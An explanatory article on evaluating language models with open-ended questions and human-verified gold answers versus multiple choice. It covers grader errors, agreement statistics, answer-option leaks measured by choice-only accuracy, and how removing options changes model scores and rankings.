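# Open-ended evaluation of language models with human-verified answers: the case for it, its costs and the difficulty of scoring

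## Questions, gold answers and graders

A language model is a program that has learned to write text from a very large body of text; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. A model's abilities are usually measured with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks given to every model and a rule that turns the outputs into a score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark slightly more strictly, as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. Its example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write a short answer to each problem, and the metric is exact match, meaning that a program compares the text of the response with a stored answer. Nobody observes the reasoning directly, so the score measures it only as well as the task and metric represent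 it.

A multiple-choice question comes with answer options, one right and the rest wrong (the wrong ones are called distractors), while an open-ended question requires the model to write its own answer. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 40.0% used multiple choice at least in part, 46.4% used free responses and 38.5% used short free responses of a few words. Some benchmarks mixed formats.

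### One question in two formats

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) presents one physics question in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The question comes from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. The problem is to find the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen doubles in volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The gold answer, meaning the stored answer treated as correct in grading, is zero, because the gas gains about 2.88 joules per kelvin and its surroundings lose the same amount.

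The multiple-choice version of the question has ten options, ranging from −4.8 to 5.0, and the correct answer, zero, is option G. Gemma3-27B-Instruct, a model from Google, calculated 2.88 for the gas alone. That value was not in the list, so it chose the nearest one, 3.2, which is option E. A program can grade this answer just by comparing its letter with G.

Without the options, the same model did the same calculation and got 2.89 J/K. It was wrong again, but this time a grader had to read the working, find the final answer and decide whether "2.89 J/K" was equivalent to the gold answer, "0 J/K". That is easy enough here. It would have been harder if the model had written that the gas gains 2.88 J/K and the surroundings lose the same amount, because those changes add up to 0 J/K but the answer doesn't state the total.

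The list of options was also flawed. Nine of the ten values had the unit J/K, but the zero (option G) did not, so a test-taker could have picked it as the odd one out without reading the question. Choice-only accuracy measures this kind of leak. It is the share of multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly when it sees only the options, and on several popular benchmarks it is far above chance.

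Chandak and colleagues write the difference between the formats in set notation. Let Q be a question and A(Q) the set of all correct answers to it. In the open format the model receives Q, writes a response R, and the grader has to settle whether

R ∈ A(Q),

that is, whether the response belongs to the set of correct answers. In multiple choice the model receives Q together with a list {a, w₁, …, wₙ}, where a is one member of A(Q) and every w lies outside it, and the response counts as correct only if it is a. However large A(Q) may be, the list holds exactly one member of it. Grading becomes trivial, but the task has changed too, from producing a correct answer to telling one apart from a few incorrect ones.

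Anyone who can reliably tell whether a single proposed answer is right can solve any multiple-choice question by testing the options one at a time. But someone who can pick the best option from a list may not be able to judge a single answer, because multiple choice guarantees that one of the options is right. Whether writing an answer is harder than checking one depends on how many answers are right. If there is only one, whoever can write it can also check other people's answers against it, while someone who can only check might have to go through an enormous number of candidates. If many answers are right, writing one can be easier than checking one. For example, it is easy to draw two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links, but it can be very hard to establish that two given networks have different structures.

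Multiple choice was meant from the start to make grading easy. Frederick J. Kelly, an American educator, introduced it in *The Kansas silent reading test* (1915) as a quick, objective alternative to essay marking. His doctoral dissertation had examined how much teachers' marks varied, according to Davidson's *A Short History of Standardised Tests*.

### Why a written answer is hard to grade

If A(Q) held a single string of characters, exact match would settle every case. Mathematics is almost this simple, because although a quantity can be written in endlessly many ways, a program can often use the rules of algebra to check that two of them are equal. Ordinary language has no such rules, and no one could list all the acceptable wordings in advance. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326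 short factual questions, and its grading instructions illustrate the problem. One example asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, with the gold answer "Malia Obama and Sasha Obama". The grader should accept the two names in lower case and in reverse order. It should also accept a paragraph that calls the daughters Malia Ann and Natasha Marian, adds the names they commonly go by, and gives their birthdays. It should reject "Malia" alone, and also an answer that adds Susan to the two correct names.

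The boundary of A(Q) is also partly a matter of convention. If a response offers three pairs of names, one of them right, and commits to none, Wei and colleagues' instructions class it as incorrect. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned version of the benchmark with 1,000 questions, classes almost the same response as not attempted. *Judging the Judges* (2024) instructed its human graders to reject "December" where the gold answer was "December 20", but to accept "December 20, in Paris" as long as the extra detail was not wrong. For numbers, Haas and colleagues include the accepted range in the gold answer. The longitude of Lilongwe, for example, is given as 33.7738, and anything between 33.7586 and 33.8022 is accepted. Two evaluations with the same questions, gold answers and responses can therefore produce different scores.

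All of these are short answers, meaning a name, number, date or phrase that can be checked against one gold answer. A long answer, such as an explanation, plan or report, needs several criteria because part of it can be right while another part is wrong or missing. Graders commonly score long answers with a rubric, which is a list of separately marked criteria, usually with points. Wei and colleagues chose short answers because a long response can contain dozens of factual claims. They acknowledge that a model that gives accurate short answers may not be accurate over several paragraphs.

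The term "open-ended" is used in different senses, which can mislead. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), uses it only for evaluations with many possible correct responses, typically where objective grading criteria are hard to define. It classes questions with set answers as "question-answer pairs". The wider sense of "open-ended" covers both types, since the model has to write its answer in either case.

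### Who or what decides

A grader is whoever or whatever decides if a response is correct: a person, a program or a language model. The source of the grader's judgement matters more than the kind of grader. The most direct source is a person reading each response, but this is slow. In the answer-matching study, two authors graded responses to MMLU-Pro questions by hand, with web search and calculators, and needed about a minute for each. For GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult science questions, they needed about five minutes per question, with four responses to grade each time. They compared each response with the gold answer rather than relying on their own expertise, which could not have covered all those fields.

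With a gold answer, people decide once what the right answer is, and the grader only has to compare each response with it. Exact match compares the text. In answer matching, a model sees the question, the gold answer and the response, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. In reference-free judging, a model decides whether the response is correct without seeing a gold answer. Chandak and colleagues stress how different answer matching and reference-free judging are. A model can compare two answers without being able to solve the problem, but judging without a gold answer more or less requires that ability. The common label "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model) can refer to either, so it helps to check whether a paper's judge saw a gold answer.

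Even then the separation is not perfect. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the gold answers in four question sets with wrong ones and had thirteen models grade responses against the replacements. A grader that only compared the two would have done as well as before. On the science question set SciQ, the grading accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, and from 99.1% to 77.1% when it was wrong but plausible. In the worst failures, the grader rejected a response that matched the replacement, apparently because it relied on its own knowledge instead. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 and 1.3 points in the same two tests. Random replacements are often absurd, so GPT-4o's drop to 49.8% exaggerates the everyday risk. Plausible replacements are closer to gold answers that are out of date or were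 wrong from the start, and a grader that relies on its own knowledge in those cases can hide the error in the data.

### What "human-verified" can mean

A gold answer has authority only because somebody checked it. It counts as human-verified only if at least one person other than its author checked it by a stated procedure. Checks that meet this minimum can take very different amounts of work.

Among the lightest checks are those for *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level questions, whose reviewers were told that the average review would take three to five minutes. They were asked to consider whether the answer made sense as a possible response, but if they lacked the knowledge, or if solving the question would take more than five minutes, "that is okay". Such a review can catch an unclear question or an answer of the wrong kind, but it is unlikely to catch a subtle error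 in a derivation.

A more careful reviewer works through the item while looking at the proposed answer. For *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), 17 experts with at least a master's degree spent 945 hours screening and revising problems. They confirmed that each target answer was well defined, checked the reasoning that led to it, and kept 449 questions. The weakness of this method is that reviewers start from the proposed answer and can more easily follow someone else's argument to a wrong conclusion than reach that conclusion on their own.

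A checker who can't see the proposed answer isn't tempted to accept it. For SimpleQA, a second person answered every question without seeing the first person's answer, and Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers agreed. Two people can still agree on a wrong answer because they read the same faulty web page, so Wei and colleagues also required supporting sources from at least two different websites.

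Some projects recheck questions already in use. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of Humanity's Last Exam, used experts from two separate supplier teams, with additional doctoral-level reviewers for contentious cases. Items that several strong models failed could be audited again, but the experts decided whether the answers were correct. Readers can rarely tell from a dataset's label which of these procedures was used.

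### Errors and agreement

Graders also make mistakes. They can mark a wrong response correct (a false positive) or a right response incorrect (a false negative). When Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions, their model grader marked 56 of the answers incorrect. They read all 56 and found 15 false negatives.

The direction matters because it pushes the score. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, compared a model grader with human raters on answers written by GPT-4o:

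| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The grader and the humans agreed on 88.3% of the answers. But the humans accepted 72.0% of them and the grader only 62.1%, so GPT-4o's score came out about ten points too low. Many of the answers the grader wrongly rejected were consistent with the gold answer but less specific. Reference-free judges tend instead to accept wrong answers. When Chandak and colleagues examined strong models as reference-free judges, more than 80% of the errors were false positives, which inflate the score of the model under test.

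The plain rate of agreement is a poor measure of a grader. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a "grader" that marks everything correct will agree with a careful human 70% of the time while contributing nothing. Scott's π corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Pₑ is the square of the average share of responses that the two graders mark correct, plus the square of the average share they mark incorrect. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

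Suppose two graders agree on 90 of 100 responses and each marks 80 correct. By chance, both would say "correct" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would say "incorrect" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so Pₑ is 0.68. Then π is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. If each had marked only 50 correct, the same 90 agreements would have given π = 0.80, because less agreement would be expected by chance. The grader in the example above that marks everything correct has a π of about −0.18.

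Many papers instead report Cohen's κ, which calculates chance agreement from each grader's own share of "correct" verdicts rather than from the average of the two. Chandak and colleagues prefer π because, for a given rate of agreement, κ rises as the graders' shares diverge, even though that difference distorts the score. In practice the two measures are often close, and the legal figures in the table give about 0.74 on both. The two human raters in the legal study, who graded independently using the gold answers and the relevant legal documents, reached a κ of 0.88 with each other.

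## How answer options raise scores

The right option in the nitrogen problem stood out because it was the only one without a unit. One flawed question proves little, so Chandak and colleagues measured how much the options in well-known benchmarks reveal about the answer. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which means they trained it further, in this case to pick the right option without seeing the question. If a benchmark came with separate training questions, they used those. Otherwise they split the test questions at random, trained on one half and measured accuracy on the other. If the options contained no clues, accuracy should have stayed close to chance.

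| Benchmark | Options | Chance | Choice-only accuracy | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 51% | 0.46 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25% | 87% | 0.83 |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 25% | 93% | 0.91 |

The last column rescales accuracy so that benchmarks with different numbers of options can be compared. With k options and accuracy A, the rescaled value is (kA − 1) / (k − 1), which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The model's score is closest to chance on MMLU, which draws partly on real examinations such as the US medical licensing exam, but it is still clearly above chance. On MMMU-Pro, which asks about images, the model answered 51% of the questions correctly without seeing either the image or the question.

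These figures are lower bounds on how much the options reveal about the right answer, because a better classifier might find more. For two-option questions, the best possible accuracy from the options alone is (1 + TV) / 2. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the probability distribution of option pairs with the right answer first differs from that of pairs with the right answer second. It is 0 if the text gives no clue to the order and 1 if the text always reveals the order. An accuracy of 83% on TruthfulQA v2 therefore implies a TV of at least about 0.66. DeBERTa, an older model with roughly 500 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), did about as well as a modern language model on TruthfulQA v2, MMLU and HellaSwag, although it learned nothing from the benchmarks with ten options.

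In HellaSwag, a model must choose the most sensible continuation of a short text. Earlier researchers found that models prompted without the question could still get up to 70% of it right, so they built a corrected subset, GoldenSwag. Prompted models did worse on GoldenSwag, as intended, but models fine-tuned without the question scored higher on it than on HellaSwag. The correction had removed the clues that prompted models use but left others that models can learn through fine-tuning.

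### Options written by language models

Writing good distractors is tedious, so benchmark makers increasingly leave it to language models, which seems to make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra distractors, raising the number of options from MMLU's four to ten. Chance accuracy fell from 25% to 10%, but choice-only accuracy rose slightly, from 39% to 41%. YourBench, a tool that has a model write the questions and all the options from a document, produced an imitation of MMLU with a choice-only accuracy of 61%. GPQA took explicit measures against this kind of shortcut, but SuperGPQA, an attempt to expand it with the help of language models, still has a choice-only accuracy of 34%.

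Answer options can give away the right answer, probably because it and the distractors have different origins. If an examiner wrote the right answer and a model wrote most of the wrong ones, a classifier can find the right answer by learning to tell the two writers apart. One MMLU-Pro question asks which components of eukaryotic cells are missing from bacteria. The right option lists six components and each of the nine wrong ones lists three, so a test-taker could pick it out without knowing what a eukaryotic cell is.

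This explanation doesn't cover YourBench, where one model writes everything. The comparison between MMLU and MMLU-Pro is also not a controlled experiment, because MMLU-Pro's makers removed questions that most models answered correctly as well as changing the distractors.

### TruthfulQA and its repair

TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that much of its multiple-choice version could be solved without seeing the questions. Turner went through 256 items and found two tricks for doing this.

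One trick is to rule out any option that implies another. An item about the meaning of the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" has four options, including that it is about smoking weed and that it is about smoking marijuana. These two mean the same thing, and only one option can be right, so both must be wrong. The other trick is to pick the odd one out. An item asks what happens if you stare at your own reflection in a lake, and one option is that nothing happens, while in the others you die, drown, fall in or fall in love.

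Turner then had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply both tricks to the options with the questions hidden. Each trick left a set of possible answers, and Turner guessed at random from the smaller set. This got about two thirds of the items right, compared with 22.4% for random guessing among all the options. Turner estimated that applying the tricks perfectly would have got 79.6% right, but has since said that this figure may be a little high.

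The flaw came from reusing material made for open-ended grading. TruthfulQA began as a set of open-ended questions, and many of its reference answers were deliberate paraphrases of one another, so that a grader could recognise a free response in different wordings. When these answers appeared together in a list of options, the paraphrases gave clues to which option was correct.

The benchmark's creators soon responded with *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025), which introduced a version with one right and one wrong option, kept similar in length and format where possible. They also argued that models had not made much use of the old clues. If the extra options had helped models narrow down the answer, capable models should have scored higher on the old version, but nearly all of them scored higher on the new one. Scores on the two versions also correlated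 very closely.

The first part of that argument is weak because guessing is much easier with two options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest will get 80% on the new version and about 69% on the old one. It could gain several points from clues in the old version and still do better on the new one. The correlation is better evidence, though it would also be high if all the models used the clues to a similar degree.

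The new version is the "TruthfulQA v2" in the table above. Chandak and colleagues' classifier got 83% on it with the question hidden, so giving the answer options similar length and format evidently didn't remove all the clues. *Judging by the Cover* (2026), a later audit of surface clues in the benchmark, offers a pruned version with 476 questions.

### What the classifier doesn't show

A fine-tuned classifier's accuracy shows how much information the options contain, not how much of it a model uses during an ordinary test. When Chandak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B with the MMLU-Pro options alone, it got 23% right without fine-tuning, compared with 41% after it. They also acknowledge that a model that can guess from the options may still answer from the question when it has one. Subtracting 41 points, or the 31 points above chance, from a model's MMLU-Pro score would therefore be a mistake.

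A direct test has to give the same model the same questions with and without options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) did this with 27 models and 15 benchmarks. Some of the models were reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The others were asked to write out their reasoning, so the main difference between the formats was whether the model had the options while it reasoned.

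In the free format, the model got only the question, reasoned about it and wrote an answer. In ordinary multiple choice, it got the question and options together and could use both in its reasoning. Raman and colleagues also used a two-stage format, in which the model first reasoned about the question alone, then received the options and had to name a letter immediately.

Every model above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when it could see the options while reasoning than in the free format, and the gap was even larger for reasoning models. In the two-stage format, where models saw the options only after they had finished reasoning, they lost most of this advantage, and multiple-choice scores remained a good proxy for free-answer scores.

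### How much is guessing?

Some of the gap is ordinary luck, since a model that can't solve a problem can still guess. Suppose that a model solves a share A of the questions without options, and guesses blindly among k options on the rest. Its multiple-choice score should then be

A + (1 − A)/k,

which for four options is 0.75 × A + 0.25. Raman and colleagues added this bonus to the free-format scores and called what remained of the gap "exploitation". A model with 50% in the free format would be expected to get 62.5% with four options. If it actually gets 85%, guessing explains 12.5 points of the 35-point gap and leaves 22.5 points unexplained. Nearly every model in the study scored higher with options than the correction predicted.

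The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or has no idea. A model that can rule out two of the four options and then guesses will be right half the time, and the formula counts the excess over the one in four expected from blind guessing as exploitation. This is fair if the aim is to predict how a model will do without options, but harsh if readers take "exploitation" to mean that the model has no relevant knowledge.

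Another innocent explanation is that a model makes a small mistake, finds that its result isn't on the list and picks the nearest option. Gemma did this in the nitrogen problem, although the option it picked was also wrong. This explained only about 23% of the questions that a reasoning model got right with options and wrong without them. The share was much higher for some other models, up to 86% for the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

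Some of the 30 to 40 point gap may come from correct free answers that were marked wrong. Raman and colleagues used a program, not a person or a language model, to compare free answers with the gold answers. The program could handle numbers and algebraic expressions, and they excluded from the comparison any question whose gold answer it could not process. But it could still reject a correct number with a unit attached, a problem that doesn't arise when the answer is a letter.

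Grading probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because Chandak and colleagues found large drops even with answer matching, which can recognize a right answer in different words. They kept only questions that their human annotators considered specific enough and that had a single right answer. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20% across models when the options were removed, and the best model they tested scored 60%. In a separate comparison of Alibaba's Qwen models, those with seven or eight billion parameters already seemed close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro and on MATH, a set of competition problems, when they had options. Without options, even the 32-billion-parameter versions scored only around 60%. Some models lose more than others, so their ranking can also change.

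### What reasoning models gain

Raman and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally the best at using options. Size made no clear difference within this group, and the three models that gained most had fewer than 14 billion parameters. This is partly a ceiling effect, because nearly all reasoning models scored above 90% with options. A stronger model could therefore outscore a weaker one mainly in the free format, which makes its measured gain smaller. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 77.34% without options, so it could have gained at most 22.66 points from them. A small gap therefore does not prove that a very strong model ignores the options.

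Raman and colleagues also ran models on the answer options alone to see where the gain came from. Unlike Chandak and colleagues, they did not train the models for this task. Most models beat random guessing, and the weakest reasoning model did better than the strongest non-reasoning model. The best, Qwen3-32B, scored 13 points above chance.

The clues were mostly in benchmarks that were originally multiple choice. GSM8K, MATH and a set of programming questions originally had free-form answers, and other researchers converted them to multiple choice by using wrong answers from 60 open-source models as distractors. Models that saw only the options often did no better than chance on these converted sets, and sometimes did worse. Whether a distractor was a real mistake therefore probably matters more than whether a person or a model produced it, because wrong answers from real attempts tend to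 look like answers to the problem, while invented ones may look like filler.

Clues in the options alone can't account for the whole gain, and Raman and colleagues tried to isolate the rest. They subtracted the model's options-only score from its ordinary multiple-choice score, subtracted the random-guessing score from its two-stage score, and compared the results. In the two-stage format, a model sometimes works out the right answer and then names the wrong letter, so they counted a question as solved if either the written answer or the letter was right. This rule favours the two-stage format, but all but one of the models they could test this way still did better with ordinary multiple choice.

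The rest of the increase must come from using the question and the options together. For example, given the equation x³ − 4x = 15 and the options 2, 3, 4 and 5, a model can try each number and stop at 3 without knowing how to solve a cubic equation. A choice-only test would miss this because the options alone give no clue to the answer.

Harder distractors don't reliably reduce how much models gain from the answer options. On the rescaled measure in the table above, most models gained less from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's, but two models from the French company Mistral gained more. Reasoning models gained more from the supposedly harder MMLU-Pro options than the other models gained from MMLU's. The trained classifier also did better on MMLU-Pro, scoring 0.34 compared with 0.19 on MMLU. A possible explanation is that a prompted model uses only some of the available clues, while a classifier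 trained on thousands of examples can learn patterns specific to one benchmark.

The 2026 conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds that the wrong option a model picks is often misleading about its actual mistake. Gemma's choice in the nitrogen problem, for instance, did not show that it had left out the surroundings.

### Taking the right answer off the list

If a model relies on finding the right answer among the options, removing that answer should lower its score. Raman and colleagues put the statement "No other option is correct" into every list of options. It replaced the right answer in one question out of k and a randomly chosen wrong answer in the others, so a model could not do well by always choosing the statement or always avoiding it.

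With the question hidden, this cut the reasoning models' lead over the other models from 12.63 to 5.29 points. The reasoning models also chose the statement 55.82% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time. Their written reasoning often raised the possibility of a trick question.

When reasoning models could see the question and try to solve it before the options appeared, their accuracy was 2 to 15 points lower than in ordinary multiple choice. That is an average over all questions, most of which still had their right answer on the list, so the loss on the others was probably much larger. When the right answer was missing, DeepSeek-R1 70B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, recognised this in 58% of cases and chose a wrong answer in the rest. When the right answer was listed, it correctly rejected the statement that no other option was correct 94% of the time.

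Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a simpler version of this test in medicine. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice benchmark, and replaced the right answer, such as "Reassurance", with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether the replacement was correct, which left 68 usable questions. The replacement can be wrong because many medical questions ask for the best course of action, and when the best option is removed, the second best may be defensible.

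All six models scored lower. The two reasoning models fell least, DeepSeek-R1 from 92.65% to 83.82% and OpenAI's o3-mini from 95.59% to 79.41%. The other four lost between 26 and 38 percentage points, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 80.88% to 42.65%. Bedi and colleagues argue that the drop suggests pattern matching, because the clinical facts are the same and a model that reasons through the medicine should not be affected.

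I would be wrong to read the drop as a pure measure of that.

Choosing "None of the other answers" requires rejecting every other option, which is harder than recognising one good answer, for doctors as well as for models. The statement was also correct in all 68 changed questions, so the test can't distinguish a model that tends to avoid such answers from one that can't reason. Raman and colleagues' design guards against this by making the statement wrong most of the time. They also found that reasoning models tend to choose it, at least when the question is hidden, which might partly explain why those models' scores fell least here. The sample is also small, and DeepSeek-R1's drop amounts to six questions.

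### Clever guesses and shallow ones

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2026), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, dispute the usual view among researchers that success with the question hidden is a sign of a bad benchmark or a model that cheats. They tested twelve models on 1,000 items from each of MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC (a set of school science questions), with the question shown or hidden and with or without written reasoning. All the models beat chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning improved accuracy from the options alone in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and longer reasoning helped only slightly more.

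Balepur and colleagues then read 180 pieces of choice-only reasoning on ARC by three models and found five strategies. Some were as shallow as critics suspect, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. But the models also recalled relevant facts, sorted the options by their properties (three of them are non-renewable resources, say) and rejected options that were false in themselves, for instance because spiders don't eat grass. Often they guessed the missing question and answered that. When a model guessed the question and got the answer right, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it got the answer wrong. Shallow clues were more common in failures than in successes.

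These findings depend on whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks. Models mostly kept the same answer when they had to write out their reasoning, GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from the reasoning more than 90% of the time, and when the researchers planted clues such as duplicate options, the models mentioned them in their reasoning. The researchers call this "soft evidence", which seems right. A model could pass all three checks and still leave out what decided its answer. It could also have seen the questions during training, since ARC and MMLU have been public for years. None of the guessed questions matched the original word for word, but a model can remember a question without reproducing it exactly.

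Even if every guess were clever, multiple-choice scores would still overestimate how often a model would be right without the options. Working out a hidden question from four options is a real skill that deserves some credit, and Balepur and colleagues make a good case against calling all choice-only success cheating. But a user who asks a chatbot about a rash or a contract supplies no options, so the skill doesn't help.

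They also found that the size of the problem varies. On ARC and MMLU, models did far better with the question than without it, so they can't have been relying on the options alone. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Cohere's Command R scored about the same with and without the question when they answered without reasoning. With reasoning, the question again made a clear difference. Anyone who has to keep the multiple-choice format can easily check for this problem by running the benchmark with and without the questions.

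Reading a model's reasoning can then show which questions to repair. One ARC question asks which of four things could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that releases heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. With the question hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a kitchen item that would also be correct, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle as the odd one out.

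## When to choose open questions over multiple choice

The choice between open questions and multiple choice depends first on what people ask models. Models score higher when they are given answer options. This would matter less if people normally supplied options, because a multiple-choice test would then resemble ordinary use, and the skill of working back from a list would be worth measuring.

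### What people ask chatbots

Researchers usually quote 7.2% as the share of user requests that resemble multiple-choice questions. Raman and colleagues give this figure for ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared through a browser extension. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) reached it by adding the requests to evaluate something (4.3%) and the requests to compare things (2.9%) from a 2023 analysis of the logs. The figure is best read as an upper limit, because someone who asks for an opinion on an essay hasn't supplied a list of options.

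Newer studies describe what users ask for in more detail, though they also don't count how many requests come with answer options. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) labelled 3,077 information-seeking queries by hand, trained classifiers on them and ran the classifiers on more than 1.8 million real prompts. On average, 40% of the prompts were searches for information. About 60% of those searches were analytical, meaning they called for comparison, advice or judgement, and the rest asked for facts that a single source could settle. These averages suggest that only about one prompt in six (40% of 40%) is a factual question that fits a short gold answer.

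Public chat logs are not a fair sample of chatbot use. *How2Everything* (2026) compares two such logs with OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT. Requests for specific information made up 18.3% of ChatGPT conversations, but 13.5% of one public log and 8.7% of the other. The next largest ChatGPT categories in the comparison were editing or critiquing a text (10.6%), tutoring (10.2%) and how-to advice (8.5%). Students may well paste multiple-choice exercises into tutoring conversations, but answer options seem unlikely to play much part in the other categories.

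Usage data also weaken the case for open questions with a single gold answer. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to label 500 real queries to GPT-4 by how many valid answers they had. The model found more than one valid answer for 75% of the queries, including 89 with infinitely many, and labelled more than 75% as underspecified. These are a model's labels on a small sample from one log. Still, usage data are stronger evidence against answer options than for short gold answers, and an evaluation meant to cover ordinary use will need some long answers too.

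### Choosing and producing

In addition to making a case based on realism, Balepur and colleagues argue in their position paper that picking an answer and producing one are separate skills. Models are often inconsistent between the two, so a good score on picking answers is weak evidence that a model can produce them.

Allowing only one right option can suit some subjects badly. One commonsense question asks how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves. The options are relieved, accomplished and proud. The answer key marks "accomplished" as correct, although people rated another option as more plausible. In the study this example comes from, people preferred an option marked wrong more than 20% of the time. Removing the options wouldn't help here, because the scoring would still treat only one of several defensible answers as correct.

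Their remaining argument comes from research on students. Multiple-choice questions test recall, understanding and application reasonably well, but it is hard to write ones that test analysis, evaluation or the creation of something new. Students can also pick the right option without fully understanding it, and having to write an answer reveals this. Models may not fail in the same ways as students, but the experiments with hidden questions and missing options suggest a similar conclusion.

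Balepur and colleagues would keep multiple choice for reading comprehension and for tasks that consist of choosing, such as deciding which of two responses is better. For other tasks, they propose open questions with short answers, or a hybrid in which the model picks an option and explains why. In their example of the hybrid, a model is asked what heat, light and sound are all forms of. It picks "fuel" and then explains that all three are forms of energy. A grader that reads only the letter would give no credit, but the explanation shows that the model knew the answer.

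The hybrid saves less work than they suggest. They want someone to check the explanation for factual accuracy, for plausibility and for whether it supports the chosen option. Avoiding that kind of grading was the main reason for using multiple choice.

### Does the ranking change?

A team that only wants to pick the best of several models can use multiple choice if it inflates every model's score by about the same amount. Chandak and colleagues tested whether rankings hold up without options, using 17 models and the questions that their annotators had judged answerable in that form (493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond). Several models changed rank by statistically significant margins. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to rise when they had to write their own answers. Gemma-3 27B and DeepSeek-R1 70B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and Microsoft's WizardLM 2 and Meta's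 Llama-4 Scout dropped on GPQA-Diamond. Chandak and colleagues didn't test why, but they plausibly suspect that companies tune the first group for conversation, while developers of open models are judged by their multiple-choice scores.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, got the opposite result. They tested six chatbots with web search on questions about the day's BBC News stories in six languages. The main study used five options per question, but on one extra day, April 6, 2026, they asked the same questions in both formats, which gave 850 pairs of answers. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on which of three language models graded the free answers against the gold answers. All three graders agreed on 805 of the 850. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell least without options (11 points)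 and GPT-4o-mini's fell most (22 points), but the ranking of the six chatbots was identical in both formats, whichever grader was used.

Blind guessing among five options would raise a score of 70% to about 76%, so it explains only roughly 6 of the 16 points. The options may also have helped a chatbot identify the fact being tested. For example, according to English-language shipping reports, Indians make up 10–12% of the world's merchant sailors, but the BBC Hindi article behind one question gave 7%. A chatbot that finds the first figure but doesn't see it among the options has a reason to keep looking, which it wouldn't have with an open question.

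The two ranking results don't contradict each other. Suppose that model A leads model B by g points with options, and that removing the options costs A a drop of d(A) and B a drop of d(B). The order reverses only if

d(A) − d(B) > g,

that is, if the leader loses more than the follower by a margin larger than its lead. If A scores 80% and B 76%, and A loses 25 points while B loses 15, B comes out ahead by 61% to 55%.

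In the news study, the strongest chatbots lost the least accuracy on open questions and the weakest lost the most, which tends to widen the gaps between them. The chatbots also differed widely in ability. Over the full two weeks of the main study, their multiple-choice scores ranged from 69.0% to 95.6%, and GPT-5 led GPT-4o-mini by 16 points. The two formats may agree on the order of the top chatbots partly by luck, since Gemini 3 Flash led Grok 4 by only 0.6 points over the two weeks, which is about one question out of a single day's 150.

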